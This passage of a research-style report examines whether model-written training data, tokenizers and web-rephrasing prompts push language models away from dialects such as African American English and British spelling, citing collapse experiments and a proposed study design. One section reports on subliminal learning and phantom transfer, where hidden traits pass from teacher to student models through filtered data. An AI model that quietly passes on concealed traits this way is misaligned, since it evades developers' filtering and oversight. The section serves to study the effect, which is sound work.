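| No Robots | People (annotators) | 76.51% |
| Summarize Comparisons | Models, summarizing Reddit posts | 73.18% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | People (research datasets) | 72.71% |
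| Stanford Human Preferences | People (Reddit) | 72.40% |
| OpenOrca | Models, answering FLAN prompts | 71.79% |
| FLAN Collection | People (research datasets) | 69.78% |
| Databricks Dolly 15k | People (company employees) | 65.29% |

The seven human-written datasets average 74.1% and the 14 model-written ones 82.3%. The model-written dataset is more American in 86 of the 98 possible pairings of a human-written dataset with a model-written one. Exceptions include the human-written OpenAssistant, which is more American than six model-written datasets, and the model-written OpenOrca, which is less American than five of the human-written ones.

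Three of the model-written datasets that score low for American English contain a lot of human writing: Reddit posts in Summarize Comparisons, quotations in WebGPT and research questions in OpenOrca. This is consistent with the models' own text being more American than the human text. But exceptions are easy to explain away after seeing the numbers, and any allowance made for these datasets should also be made for exceptions among the human-written ones.

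### Topic, date and nationality

The datasets differ in much more than who wrote them, and the amount of code they contain is probably the most serious problem. Web designers everywhere have to type *color* and *center* in their code, and British programmers also use the spelling *program*, so a dataset full of code looks American whoever wrote it. Several of the model-written datasets contain a lot of code, whereas Reddit advice and reading-comprehension questions contain little.

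Some British forms are also ambiguous. *Post* is the British word for *mail*, but on Reddit it nearly always means a message, so Nayeem and Rafiei removed that pair from Summarize Comparisons. They do not mention removing it from Stanford Human Preferences, which also comes from Reddit, so that dataset's 72.40% share of American forms may be too low.

Averaging over pairs limits the influence of a few common words. By that measure, the gap between model-written and human-written datasets is 6.2 percentage points for spelling and 4.5 for vocabulary, compared with 8.2 for the totals. Common topic words therefore seem to account for only part of the gap.

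The comparison between OpenOrca and FLAN comes closest to holding topic constant, because OpenOrca pairs prompts from the FLAN Collection with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenOrca is only 2.0 points more American than FLAN, but both datasets include the prompts, which shrinks the difference. If half of OpenOrca's occurrences came from prompts as American as FLAN, the models' answers would be about 74% American, still only 4 points above FLAN.

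The age of a dataset could also affect how American its English looks. American forms have been spreading worldwide, and some of the research datasets in FLAN are years older than the chatbot replies. The writers' nationality matters too, but it does not explain why Dolly looks the most British, since employees of Databricks, an American company, wrote it. Dolly includes passages they copied from Wikipedia, which was the least American of the six pretraining corpora.

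Because of these differences, the 24-point gap between Dolly and WizardLM is a poor estimate of a generator's effect on spelling. A fair test would have people and models answer the same requests and count spellings only in the answers.

### Tokenizers and probabilities

Nayeem and Rafiei also looked for the American lead in the models' tokenizers, the programs that split words into tokens before a model processes them. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the American spellings into 2.65 tokens on average and the British ones into 2.77. For the vocabulary pairs, the averages are 2.21 and 2.57. Eight of the nine tokenizers used fewer tokens for the American spellings, and the ninth, from the Italian model Velvet, showed no significant difference. All nine used fewer tokens for the American vocabulary. Part of the spelling gap may reflect length, because British forms like *colour* and *travelling* have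 an extra letter.

Developers can pass this preference on through a tokenizer, without training on any new text. Although StableLM-2 comes from a British company, its tokenizer split all the paired words exactly as GPT-4's did.

To measure which spelling the models treat as more likely, Nayeem and Rafiei put both spellings into short sentences such as *The word is colour*. They kept only pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens and compared the average negative log-probability per token, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model. They tested base and post-trained versions of five model families.

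| Model family | British minus American, base | British minus American, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| StableLM | 0.210 | 0.400 |
| Ministral | 0.213 | 0.234 |
| Gemma | 0.226 | 0.340 |
| Falcon3 | 0.303 | 0.420 |

A gap of 0.2 per token adds up to 1.2 over a six-token sentence, which makes the American version about 3.3 times as probable. A gap of 0.4 per token makes it about 11 times as probable.

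The gap grew with post-training in every model family. Kou and colleagues similarly found, using a different method, that post-training usually makes models less likely to follow a user's British spelling. But the sentences here contain no clues about the writer's country, so it is reasonable for models to prefer the more common spelling. The results also do not show which part of post-training widened the gap, because developers changed many things between the two versions of each model.

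### Answers under two instructions

Nayeem and Rafiei had ten models answer 300 search questions and 300 questions from a Reddit forum, each in about 50 words. They removed questions that contained any of the paired forms. The prompt asked for an answer in either "English" or "British English (en-GB)", and DiAlign classified the answers. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer versions have since replaced.

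| Model | Search questions, "English" | Search questions, "British English" | Reddit questions, "English" | Reddit questions, "British English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 45.3% | 77.0% | 34.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.7% | 42.3% | 73.3% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 47.3% | 69.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7% | 41.7% | 73.3% | 40.5% |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 74.0% | 69.7% | 73.3% | 67.0% |

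The percentages are the shares of answers that DiAlign classified as American. Asking for British English made a large difference for the bigger models but little for the three smallest, including StableLM. Many 50-word answers contain no word that is spelled differently in British and American English, so DiAlign has to classify them by small differences in phrasing. GPT-4o's 45% on search questions therefore doesn't show that it ignored the instruction in 45% of those answers.

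With the plain instruction, between 66% and 79% of answers were American. DiAlign classified 72% to 80% of the documents in the pretraining corpora as American, so by this measure the models' answers are no more American than the text they learned from. In the comparison of post-training datasets, however, the model-written text looked more American. DiAlign may not be sensitive enough to detect the difference in short answers, or the post-training gap may come more from topic than from who wrote the text.

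### British English as a stand-in for dialect

British English is easy to study because it has dictionaries and matching American forms, but it is also a prestige standard that schools, governments and newspapers use. A grader is unlikely to take *colour* for a mistake, whereas teachers mark *ain't nobody* as wrong. A shift toward American spelling shows that one standard can displace another, but it is weak evidence of how fast a stigmatized dialect would disappear, or whether it would do so for the same reasons.

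The count also cannot detect AAE, whose speakers normally use American spelling. Deleting every AAE text from a dataset would hardly change its share of American spellings and might even lower it. Singlish and Nigerian English speakers learn British spelling at school, so a drop in British forms could mean less text from Singapore and Nigeria, whether or not that text contains dialect.

### AAE in pretraining corpora

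*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 pretraining corpora for African American English (AAE). It used a classifier that earlier researchers had built from tweets, and counted a document as AAE if that was the most likely label. The share ranged from 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, whose developers kept only educational pages. In C4, the classifier labelled 280,604 of about 365 million documents as AAE, or 0.08%.

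Even these figures probably overstate the amount of recognizable AAE. Three native speakers with training in linguistics judged 1,054 of the C4 texts. They found AAE features in only 44.7% of texts that the classifier had given an AAE probability of 0.5 to 0.6, and in 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. But the classifier can also miss AAE in a document that is mostly in Standard English, such as a news story that quotes an AAE speaker.

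The annotators judged 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not look like human writing. Others were advertisements in borrowed slang, such as "Ball out by clicking the link below", or forum posts that exaggerated the dialect. One text was in Hawaiian Creole. About 12% of the AAE documents in C4 shared at least one eight-token sequence with hip hop lyrics, which are genuine AAE but differ from everyday speech.

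The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the AAE texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% were inappropriate for a model to generate. These two figures are weak evidence because the annotators agreed on these judgments barely more often than they would by chance. They agreed much more on whether a native speaker had written a text.

Filters explain part of the shortage. C4's developers deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities and other banned terms. This filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled AAE, based on the document counts that Deas and colleagues give for C4 with and without it. They also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on documents from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than the English associated with white Americans.

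Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may influence the amount of African American English (AAE) in training data more than the filters do. Most of the filters rated transcripts of AAE conversations above lyrics and tweets, but few such transcripts are online.

C4 provides a baseline for testing whether model-written text displaces dialect. African American English (AAE) was already rare in web data before chatbots wrote much of the web, and filters had made it rarer. Preference data does not make up for this, since fewer than 1% of the prompts that Kou and colleagues searched showed features of AAE or Singlish. A later audit that finds little AAE therefore cannot show that model-written text displaced it without an earlier count from the same sources.

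### Instructions for rephrasing the web

When developers have a model rewrite web pages for pretraining, the prompt records the style they requested. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrite pages from C4 in several styles, including one simple enough for toddlers and one in question-and-answer form. In their best-known prompt, they asked for a paraphrase "in high quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia".

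Su and colleagues reused that prompt for Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's collection of web text, and added four of their own. They published all five prompts and the number of tokens each produced.

| Prompt | English that it requests | Tokens produced |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia style | High quality, as on Wikipedia | 709 billion |
| Questions and answers | Clear and concise | 500 billion |
| Extract knowledge | High quality, as in textbooks and on Wikipedia | 304 billion |
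| Knowledge list | None specified; a concise list of facts | 203 billion |
| Distill | High quality and clear | 158 billion |

Three of the five prompts call for high-quality English, and they account for about 62% of the rewritten tokens. The two that mention Wikipedia account for 54%. None of the prompts mentions dialect or instructs the model to keep the writer's voice. The distillation prompt does instruct it to preserve technical terms and specialized vocabulary, so the developers considered which words to keep, but their aim was to preserve information.

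As an illustration, take the invented AAE sentence *My sister be working late, so she don't never see the kids*. A model following the Wikipedia prompt might write:

*The author's sister usually works late and therefore never sees the children.*

The meaning survives, but *usually* replaces the habitual *be*, and the *don't* after *she* and the double negative are gone, so retention is zero out of three. The knowledge-extraction prompt could remove the sentence altogether, because it tells the model to disregard content without useful facts. The question-and-answer prompt would do the least damage, because Su and colleagues appended the questions and answers to the original passage, which they left unchanged.

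How much dialect is lost also depends on whether the original pages are kept. Nemotron-CC includes original text alongside the rewrites, which make up about 30% of its tokens. If the rewrites contained no AAE, AAE's share of the collection would be about 30% lower than in the originals alone. C4's list of banned words reduced the share of documents labelled AAE by a similar amount, about a third.

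The loss of dialect could be greater in the data used for training. Su and colleagues sorted the original pages into five quality levels with classifiers that favour educational and informative text. They used the Wikipedia prompt to clean up the lowest level, where errors and noise were most common. For their longest training run, of 15 trillion tokens, they list only text of medium quality and above. If the classifiers put an AAE post in the lowest level, as the results for other filters suggest they might, the model would have seen it only as a rewrite, if at all. Both filtering and rewriting would then have contributed to the loss of dialect.

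Developers have good reasons to rewrite more of the web. *RePro* (2025) describes a rephrasing method up to 2.9 times as fast as the one in *Rephrasing the Web* and up to 87 times as fast as another method, ReWire. Given the same computing budget, a model trained with RePro's rewrites did better in all five test categories than one trained longer on the best human-written pages. The method is meant to rewrite pages faithfully, but a rewrite can preserve a page's meaning and still standardize its grammar.

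The closest measurements of what models did when prompted to rewrite text come from Maini and colleagues, who compared 1,000 C4 documents with their rewrites. The originals read at the level of American grades 7 to 8, and the Wikipedia-style rewrites at grade 10, the same as Wikipedia, so the instruction to write like an encyclopedia evidently worked. The rewrites also had more complex sentences, although their meaning stayed close to the original. However, reading level and sentence structure don't measure dialect, and a page in simple Standard English would also have moved up.

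A direct measurement would count dialect features in the same documents before and after rewriting. It would not need a large budget, since the prompts are public and Nvidia used Mistral NeMo, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Researchers could run a few thousand posts written by AAE speakers through the five prompts and have native speakers check which features remain. They would also need to know how many such posts reach the rewriting step, because even if rewriting removed every dialect feature, it would make little difference if a filter had already removed most of the AAE.

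## Experiments that train models on model-written text

To find out what a model learns from model-written text, researchers have to train a student model on it and compare that model with one trained on human writing, since counting the dialect in the text is not enough. Several groups have run such experiments, some over many generations, but most measured vocabulary, sentence structure or gender bias. No published experiment in any language appears to have followed dialect through several generations of this training.

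### Diversity over six generations

In an early experiment, Guo, Shang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-350M, on human-written examples of a task (*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, 2023). This model wrote its own output for every example, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of OPT-350M on those outputs. They repeated this process, using each new model's outputs to train the next, until they had six models. Only the first had learned the task from human examples.

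They did this for three tasks: summarizing news articles, completing the abstracts of research papers, and writing stories from short prompts posted on Reddit. They then measured three kinds of diversity in each model's output.

- **Lexical diversity** covers the choice of words. One of the measures, distinct-3, is the number of different three-word sequences divided by the number of all such sequences. *The cat sat and the cat sat down* has six sequences, of which five are different, so it scores 83%.
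- **Syntactic diversity** covers sentence structure. A program maps the grammatical relations in each sentence, and the score is the average difference between these maps.
- **Semantic diversity** covers meaning. Another program turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the average distance between the lists.

The table gives all scores as percentages.

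| Task | Diversity | Human text | Model 1 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Lexical (distinct-3) | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| News summaries | Syntactic | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| News summaries | Semantic | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Abstracts | Lexical (distinct-3) | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Abstracts | Syntactic | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Abstracts | Semantic | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Lexical (distinct-3) | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
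| Stories | Syntactic | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Stories | Semantic | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

The models kept writing about varied subjects, but their language became less varied. Guo and colleagues concluded that diversity fell fastest in stories, the most creative task. This is true of syntactic diversity, which fell by 54% in stories between the first model and the sixth, though it also halved in news summaries. But Distinct-3 fell least in stories over the same period, by 13%, compared with 28% in news summaries and 39% in abstracts.

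Most of the lexical loss in stories came before any model had trained on model-written text. The first model learned from human stories, but its own stories scored 44.2, compared with 70.6 for the human ones. This may be partly because the researchers, like most developers, generated text with settings that favour probable words and exclude the least probable ones. With these settings, a model can lose rare forms in its first batch of text, even if it has learned how often people use them.

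For stories, the researchers also tried two variations. In one, they discarded the 20% of outputs that a classifier rated least grammatical, which made the decline much steeper. Such a classifier might well reject AAE sentences too. In the other, they added roughly one new human story for every four model-written ones in each round, which barely slowed the decline.

These scores do not measure dialect. *Sue eat apples* and *Sue eats apples* contain the same grammatical relations, so a model could start adding the *-s* without changing its syntactic diversity score. A model that wrote only AAE could also score low if its sentences were all alike. The experiment still makes a loss of dialect more plausible, because it shows that uncommon wording can be lost.

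### Constructions that spread or disappear

To study dialect, researchers would have to count individual features, as *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, 2026) does for 17 features of standard writing. Liu had GPT-2 and four other models with up to 2.8 billion parameters each write 3,000 texts, trained each model on its own texts, and repeated this ten times. Liu did not filter the texts or add human-written ones.

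GPT-2's writing came to read like a stiff essay. Connectives like *however* and *moreover* became more than twice as common, and hedges like *perhaps* rose by 44%. Exclamation marks fell by 99%, question marks by 92% and passives by 56%.

Across the five models, a feature's frequency was only weakly related to how fast it declined (a rank correlation of 0.23), although the usual explanation for such losses is that a model produces rare forms too seldom, so the next model learns them even less well. A better predictor was the feature's structural depth, meaning the number of nested grammatical relations it needs (0.54). Liu assigned a depth of 0 to *however*, 2 to questions and passives, and 3 to the subjunctive. Depth did not predict the changes when Liu trained on human text instead (0.04).

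If the same were true of dialect, the Singlish particle *lah* should outlast a construction like *ain't nobody*, because speakers can add *lah* without changing the rest of the sentence. Liu did not test this, and some results do not fit the theory. Exclamation marks have a depth of 0 but nearly disappeared from GPT-2's writing, and question marks became 44% more common in one of the other models.

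The results are a stronger reason not to rely on a single diversity score. In Liu's experiment with GPT-2, the ratio of different words to all words rose by 10% while questions were disappearing. The same kind of ratio fell in Guo and colleagues' experiment. The results may differ because Liu used a setting that discourages models from repeating words. A dialect study that reported only overall diversity could miss the loss of the habitual *be*.

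### Gender bias over five rounds

Training on model-written text may also change how a model treats different groups of people. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested this for gender in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, using a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They took 27,752 professional biographies, divided equally among 28 professions, from the Bias in Bios dataset. They trained the model first on these human-written biographies and then on model-written ones for five rounds.

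The model generated the biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography, so about half of each text was still human-written. In few-shot generation, it was given three human-written examples for a profession and wrote a new biography.

The experiments also used two training methods. In recursive training, each round continued from the previous round's model. In iterative training, each round used newly generated text but restarted from the same original model, so changes could accumulate only through the text.

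To measure bias, the researchers had the model read human biographies it had not trained on and choose between the person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they subtracted the percentage of correct answers for women from the percentage for men, and then combined the results:

overall gap = √(average of the squared gaps for all professions)

If there were only two professions, with gaps of 10 and −20 points, the overall gap would be √((100 + 400) / 2), or 15.8. Squaring stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out.

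| Training text and method | Gap, round 1 | Highest gap | Gap, round 5 | Perplexity, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 | 12.0 |
| Seeded, recursive | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 10.6 |
| Few-shot, recursive | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 | 11.3 |
| Seeded, iterative | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 15.6 |
| Few-shot, iterative | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 14.3 |

The other four versions also started from the model produced by the first round of training on human text, which had a gap of 13.2 and a perplexity of 16.1. In all four, the gap grew as soon as the model trained on model-written biographies, whereas further training on human text left it between 11 and 13. This comparison is the most useful part of the study for anyone planning a dialect experiment, because it separates the effect of model-written text from that of extra training.

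Gaps in some professions grew far more than the average. The model recognized female nurses 9 percentage points more often than male nurses after training on human text, and 43 points more often after five rounds of seeded recursive training.

Proskurina and colleagues emphasize that bias grew while perplexity was still improving. In seeded recursive training, for example, perplexity fell from 16.1 to 10.6. But they measured it on each round's training text, and model-written text is usually easier to predict than human text, so the drop does not show that the model got better at predicting human writing.

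The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 42.1% to 32.1% in seeded recursive training. It also fell to 34.6% when the model trained only on human text, so repeated training on biographies probably caused most of the decline. In few-shot recursive training, the score ended at 24.6%, about chance level, and the gender gap shrank again, so a small gap late in training can be a sign that the model is failing rather than that it is fair.

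The study measured gender bias, not dialect. It shows that training a small model on model-written text can make it more biased than training it on human text about the same professions. It is unknown whether prejudice against dialect speakers would grow in the same way, or how much dialect the model would still write.

### Dialect in one generation

*Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) comes closest to comparing student models on dialect. Its models converted standard Korean into regional dialects. One was trained on real dialect text and another on synthetic text, which the researchers made with rules extracted from a dialect collection.

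The model trained on real text changed 56% as many characters as the human versions did, and the model trained on synthetic text changed 45% as many. The gap was much wider for differences between regions, where the first model reached 76% of the human level and the second reached 31%. The model trained on synthetic text therefore produced weaker dialect, and its regional dialects were much more alike.

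This experiment used synthetic text produced by rules, asked both models to write dialect, and included only one round of training, so it does not test what happens when a generator writes in its default style. Counting changed characters also does not show whether the changes were correct.

A student model can also learn a caricature of a variety. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) describes small translation models, the students, trained on the output of larger ones, the teachers. When asked for Nigerian Pidgin, the students often produced American slang instead, some of it offensive. This slang was more common in the teachers' translations than in the text the teachers had learned from. The paper suggests that the models may have reinforced their own errors, or that the two sets of training text may have differed in subject matter.

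The claim that training on model-written text endangers dialects over several generations of models so far rests mostly on argument. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) warns that recursive training may eliminate the rare words and constructions that make dialects distinctive, but it relies on general research on such training. *Position* (2026), a paper about languages with little written text, reports a preliminary test in which those languages shifted most when researchers added 5,000 generated samples per language. It calls the long-term effect on them an open question.

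### Subliminal learning

A chatbot uses standard grammar in nearly every sentence, so a student model can learn it by imitation, as Zephyr learned its teacher's bad capitalization. Prejudice rarely shows in ordinary replies, but a student might still learn it through subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that do not visibly contain it. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025.

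*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a hidden instruction to love cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then train a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction, and ask it to name its favourite animal. If the student answers "cat" much more often than it did before training, it has picked up the preference from numbers alone.

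The effect is strongest when teacher and student come from the same base model, and it does not appear in every model. It also depends on how researchers train the student. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a student trained on 25,800 number lists named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all its weights. The student named the cat 87% of the time when trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes only a small set of added weights.

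*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA. Feng and colleagues dispute this. They also increased transfer by other means, such as penalizing large changes to the weights or adding more number lists. With full training, the student needed far more lists to acquire the preference. Developers often train on millions of examples, so the 3% figure does not prove that full training is safe.

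Data can contain a trace of the teacher's trait even when training on it does not change the student. Hu and colleagues built a program that searches for the instruction that best explains a set of number lists. In 18 of 20 attempts, it found one that named the teacher's favourite animal, sometimes from data that had not affected the student.

### Transfer between model families

Draganov and colleagues (2026) found that hidden traits can pass between unrelated models, in an experiment they call phantom transfer. This matters because developers often use one company's model to train another's. As Feng and colleagues describe the experiment, a teacher model with a hidden preference, for instance for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary requests. A program and a language model then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the preference. Student models from other families still acquired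 the preference when trained on the remaining answers.

These data may still contain traces of the preference. According to Feng and colleagues, later research found subtle ones that people and language models can often spot by reading the answers. Transfer between model families may depend on those traces, whereas number lists have so far produced only weak transfer between different base models.

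Some traces of a model's preferences resemble regional speech. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) converted the answers of models with a preference into lists of numbers representing their meaning, subtracted those of ordinary answers, and looked for the words closest to the difference. For GPT-4.1 with a preference for the United Kingdom, these words included *telly*, *bloke* and *Mum*. For a preference for New York, they included *wanna*, *kinda* and *dude*. The answers leaned towards these styles but did not necessarily contain the words themselves.

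The words differed for other teacher models, and those for Google's Gemma with the British preference included *Antiques* and *Vintage*. In GPT-4.1, at least, an attitude towards a place seems to be connected with how people there talk. The method cannot distinguish liking from dislike, so it would not identify a prejudice by itself.

### Whether covert prejudice could spread this way

The prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues measured, like a hidden preference for cats, hardly shows when a model answers ordinary questions. Jürß and Liò cite work in which a preference survived in faithful paraphrases of other text. If prejudice behaved the same way, a model that rephrases web pages might pass it on without changing what the pages say.

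A grader might pass on its default to Standard English without writing anything. Feng and colleagues also tested a method called logit-linear selection, which starts with existing pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Researchers keep the pairs whose preferred reply becomes more probable, relative to the rejected one, when a model is given a hidden instruction to show a trait. A student trained on those pairs can acquire the trait. Developers don't choose pairs this way, but the method shows that selecting from ordinary text can be enough to pass on a trait.

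These results may not apply to dialect prejudice. The experiments use strong, simple traits that researchers usually create with an explicit instruction. Dialect prejudice is a slight shift in probabilities, which may leave too faint a trace in the text for a student model to learn.

The student may also have had the prejudice before training, so finding it there does not show that it came from the teacher. Subliminal learning works best between models with the same base, but such models have learned from the same web text and probably have similar prejudices. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* reports covert bias in all ten models tested, which came from developers in several parts of the world.

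No published study appears to have tested whether covert dialect prejudice spreads through unrelated data. A test would need two teacher models made from the same base model, one less prejudiced than the other. The fine-tuning method of Kondapally and colleagues, which reduced Llama's bias on traits such as intelligence and politeness, could help create them.

Both teachers could then write algebra solutions in Standard English. Researchers could train one student on each set of solutions and give both students the matched-guise test. If the less prejudiced teacher's student was also less prejudiced, the solutions must have passed on the difference. Researchers could add a third teacher, fine-tuned on unrelated scores, to check whether fine-tuning alone has such an effect.

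### The missing experiment on dialect

The more basic question is whether students write less dialect when a model, rather than people, wrote their training text. The experiment would start with a collection of human texts in which a known share is by AAE speakers. For each text, a generator would write a counterpart of the same length, on the same topic and for the same kind of reader. Researchers would then train copies of one base model on the two collections and compare the dialect density of their output:

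loss due to the generator = density of the student trained on human text − density of the student trained on model-written text

If the first student had a density of 0.20 and the second 0.05, the loss would be 0.15. Both densities might be lower than that of the human texts, since students do not learn everything in their training data. Comparing the second student only with the human texts would wrongly attribute this shortfall to the generator.

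Some of the generator's prompts should contain AAE that it could copy, and others should give only a topic, because developers use models both to rewrite existing text and to write from scratch.

The base model must be able to write some African American English (AAE) at the start, so OLMo-2-7B would be a poor choice without preparation. Researchers could first train all copies of the model on the same AAE texts and check that they had learned to use the dialect's features.

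Each student would then write the training text for the next one, with no filtering by software or people, for five or six generations. Some runs should sample words at their full probabilities, since the usual settings exclude improbable words and might remove dialect before any student sees it. Another set of students should train only on human text for the same number of rounds, as in Proskurina and colleagues' study. Others could train on mixtures, to show how much human writing is needed to preserve dialect.

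The researchers would measure dialect both in default replies and in replies to requests for African American English. If dialect declined only in default replies, the student models would have learned a default that an instruction can override. If it also declined on request, they would be losing the ability to write it. If students trained on model-written text kept as much dialect as students trained on human text, that would be strong evidence against the claim that model-written text pushes dialect out, at least for models of that size.

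Programs can count dialect features, but they need large samples. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), researchers had models continue conversations in AAE and searched the results for five features. They found at least one in 5.0% to 7.5% of 5,000 model-written turns per setting, compared with 14% of 100 human turns. The habitual *be* and the missing *-s* were almost absent from the models' turns and did not occur in the human ones, so this sample could not have shown their loss. The features also clustered in certain conversations, so the 5,000 turns provide less independent evidence than 5,000 unrelated turns would. Native speakers would also have to check part of the output, because a student model could use the features just as often while producing a caricature of the dialect.

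Finding enough AAE writers who agree to let researchers use their texts, and paying native speakers to judge the results, would probably be harder than getting the computing power. Guo and colleagues needed about 700 hours on graphics processors for all six generations of their story experiment, and Proskurina and colleagues trained their models on a single Nvidia H100.

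## How dialect declines when no filter removes it

Without an experiment on dialect over several generations of models, theory is the best guide to what would happen. Most of the theory concerns model collapse, in which models that learn from earlier models' output gradually lose the variety of human writing. Dialect forms can disappear this way by chance. Generators also tend to write less dialect than people do, and simple arithmetic suggests that this steady bias is a bigger threat to dialect than chance.

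### How chance removes rare forms

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) divides collapse into two phases. In early collapse, a model loses rare words, facts and constructions. In late collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Models can make errors because they are too simple for the data or because training finds a poor fit, but the main cause of collapse is that every training set is a finite sample, which affects even a model that learns its data perfectly.

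Suppose a generator has learned to use a construction in one sentence out of 10,000, and it writes 10,000 sentences for the next model. On average, one of them will contain the construction, but the chance that none does is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. If none does, the next model has no examples to learn from and cannot pass the construction on, so the loss is permanent. A construction that occurs in one sentence out of 100 would appear about 100 times, and the chance that it never appears is practically zero.

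Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare events often matter to marginalized groups, and dialect forms are an example.

But developers generate very large sets, and chance matters less in a large sample. If a model produced AAE at the rate a classifier found in C4, 0.08%, a million generated documents would include 800 in AAE on average, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 28, or 3.5%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to remove AAE from a big training set, but it could still remove a rare construction or a dialect that few people write.

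### Total collapse

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calculates the exact effect of chance for a very simple language model. The model counts how often each word follows a given context (the words so far) in its training data and uses those frequencies as its probabilities. It then generates *n* examples of the next word, and the next model learns from them.

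They define total collapse as the point where one word has a probability of 1 in a given context, so that the model always continues in the same way. If each model learns only from the output of the one before, total collapse is certain to happen eventually. Until then, diversity shrinks at a steady average rate:

diversity after *m* generations = (1 − 1/n)^m × original diversity

Diversity here is the chance that two words drawn at random from the model's probabilities are different. Suppose that in the original text, *Sue* is followed by *eat* 10% of the time and *eats* 90%. The diversity is 1 − (0.1² + 0.9²), or 0.18. With 100 examples per generation, it falls only to 0.171 after five generations, and by Seddik and colleagues' lower bound, total collapse takes at least 37 generations on average. Collapse comes sooner when a context has fewer examples, and most contexts in real text are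 rare.

They also proved that each word's chance of being the sole survivor equals its original share. *Eats* would therefore become the only form in 90% of cases and *eat* in 10%. The average share of *eat* over many such contexts stays at 10%, even though each context ends up with a single form. Biologists call this process genetic drift. It removes variation within each context but does not favour the standard form overall, so a steady decline of dialect across a whole collection requires a bias.

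Seddik and colleagues also studied a mixture in which every generation learns from the same real examples plus a fixed number of examples from the previous model. The real examples prevent total collapse on average and keep the expected distance from the first model below a limit that does not depend on the number of generations. Their formula guarantees a small distance only if the amount of model text is tiny, growing with the logarithm of the amount of real text. Exceeding that amount removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily cause collapse. According to another of their formulas, diversity stays close to its original level if there are many real examples, even when model text far outweighs them.

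### Decoding and the preference for likely text

All of this assumes that a generator picks each word with the probability it has learned. But developers often lower the temperature setting, which makes likely words even likelier. At temperature *T*, the generator raises each word's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1.

At a temperature of 0.7, *eat* drops from 10% to 4.2%. If the next model learns this share perfectly and uses the same setting, *eat* drops to 1.1%, and to 0.2% after a third round. The calculation involves no sampling error, so generating more text would not prevent the decline.

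The extreme case is a model that always picks the most likely option. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives the example of a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A model that picks the more likely label every time will label everyone a nurse, and its successors will learn from data without any doctors. If the model instead labels a random two-thirds of people as nurses, the ratio stays the same.

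Shumailov and colleagues' experiment with language models also had such a bias. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from them, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. To generate text they used beam search, which tracks several possible continuations and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Over the generations, the models produced more and more text to which the first model assigned a high probability. Because beam search itself favors likely text, the experiment does not show how much of the loss came from chance and how much from beam search.

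The later models also produced text that the first model would never have written. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Unusual grammar in a late model's output may likewise be an error rather than a surviving dialect form, and a program that counts dialect features could confuse the two.

A chat model can favour Standard English even when it samples from its full probability distribution, because post-training has changed the probabilities. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* uses the term "prestige drift" for the repeated replacement of dialect forms with forms from a more prestigious variety. Each replacement may be too small to notice, but the effects accumulate.

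### A simple model of retention

A few lines of arithmetic show how fast such a bias could work. The model below is an illustration and not a forecast. It uses three quantities:

- *d* is the share of dialect in the pool of training text.
- *s* is the share of the pool that developers replace with model-written text in each round.
- *r* is retention, the dialect in the model-written text as a fraction of the dialect in the text it is based on.

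After one round, the untouched part of the pool contributes (1 − s) × d and the model-written part contributes s × r × d. With no filter, the new share is:

new d = d × (1 − s + s × r)

If *r* is 1, nothing changes. If *r* is below 1, the share shrinks by the same factor in every round.

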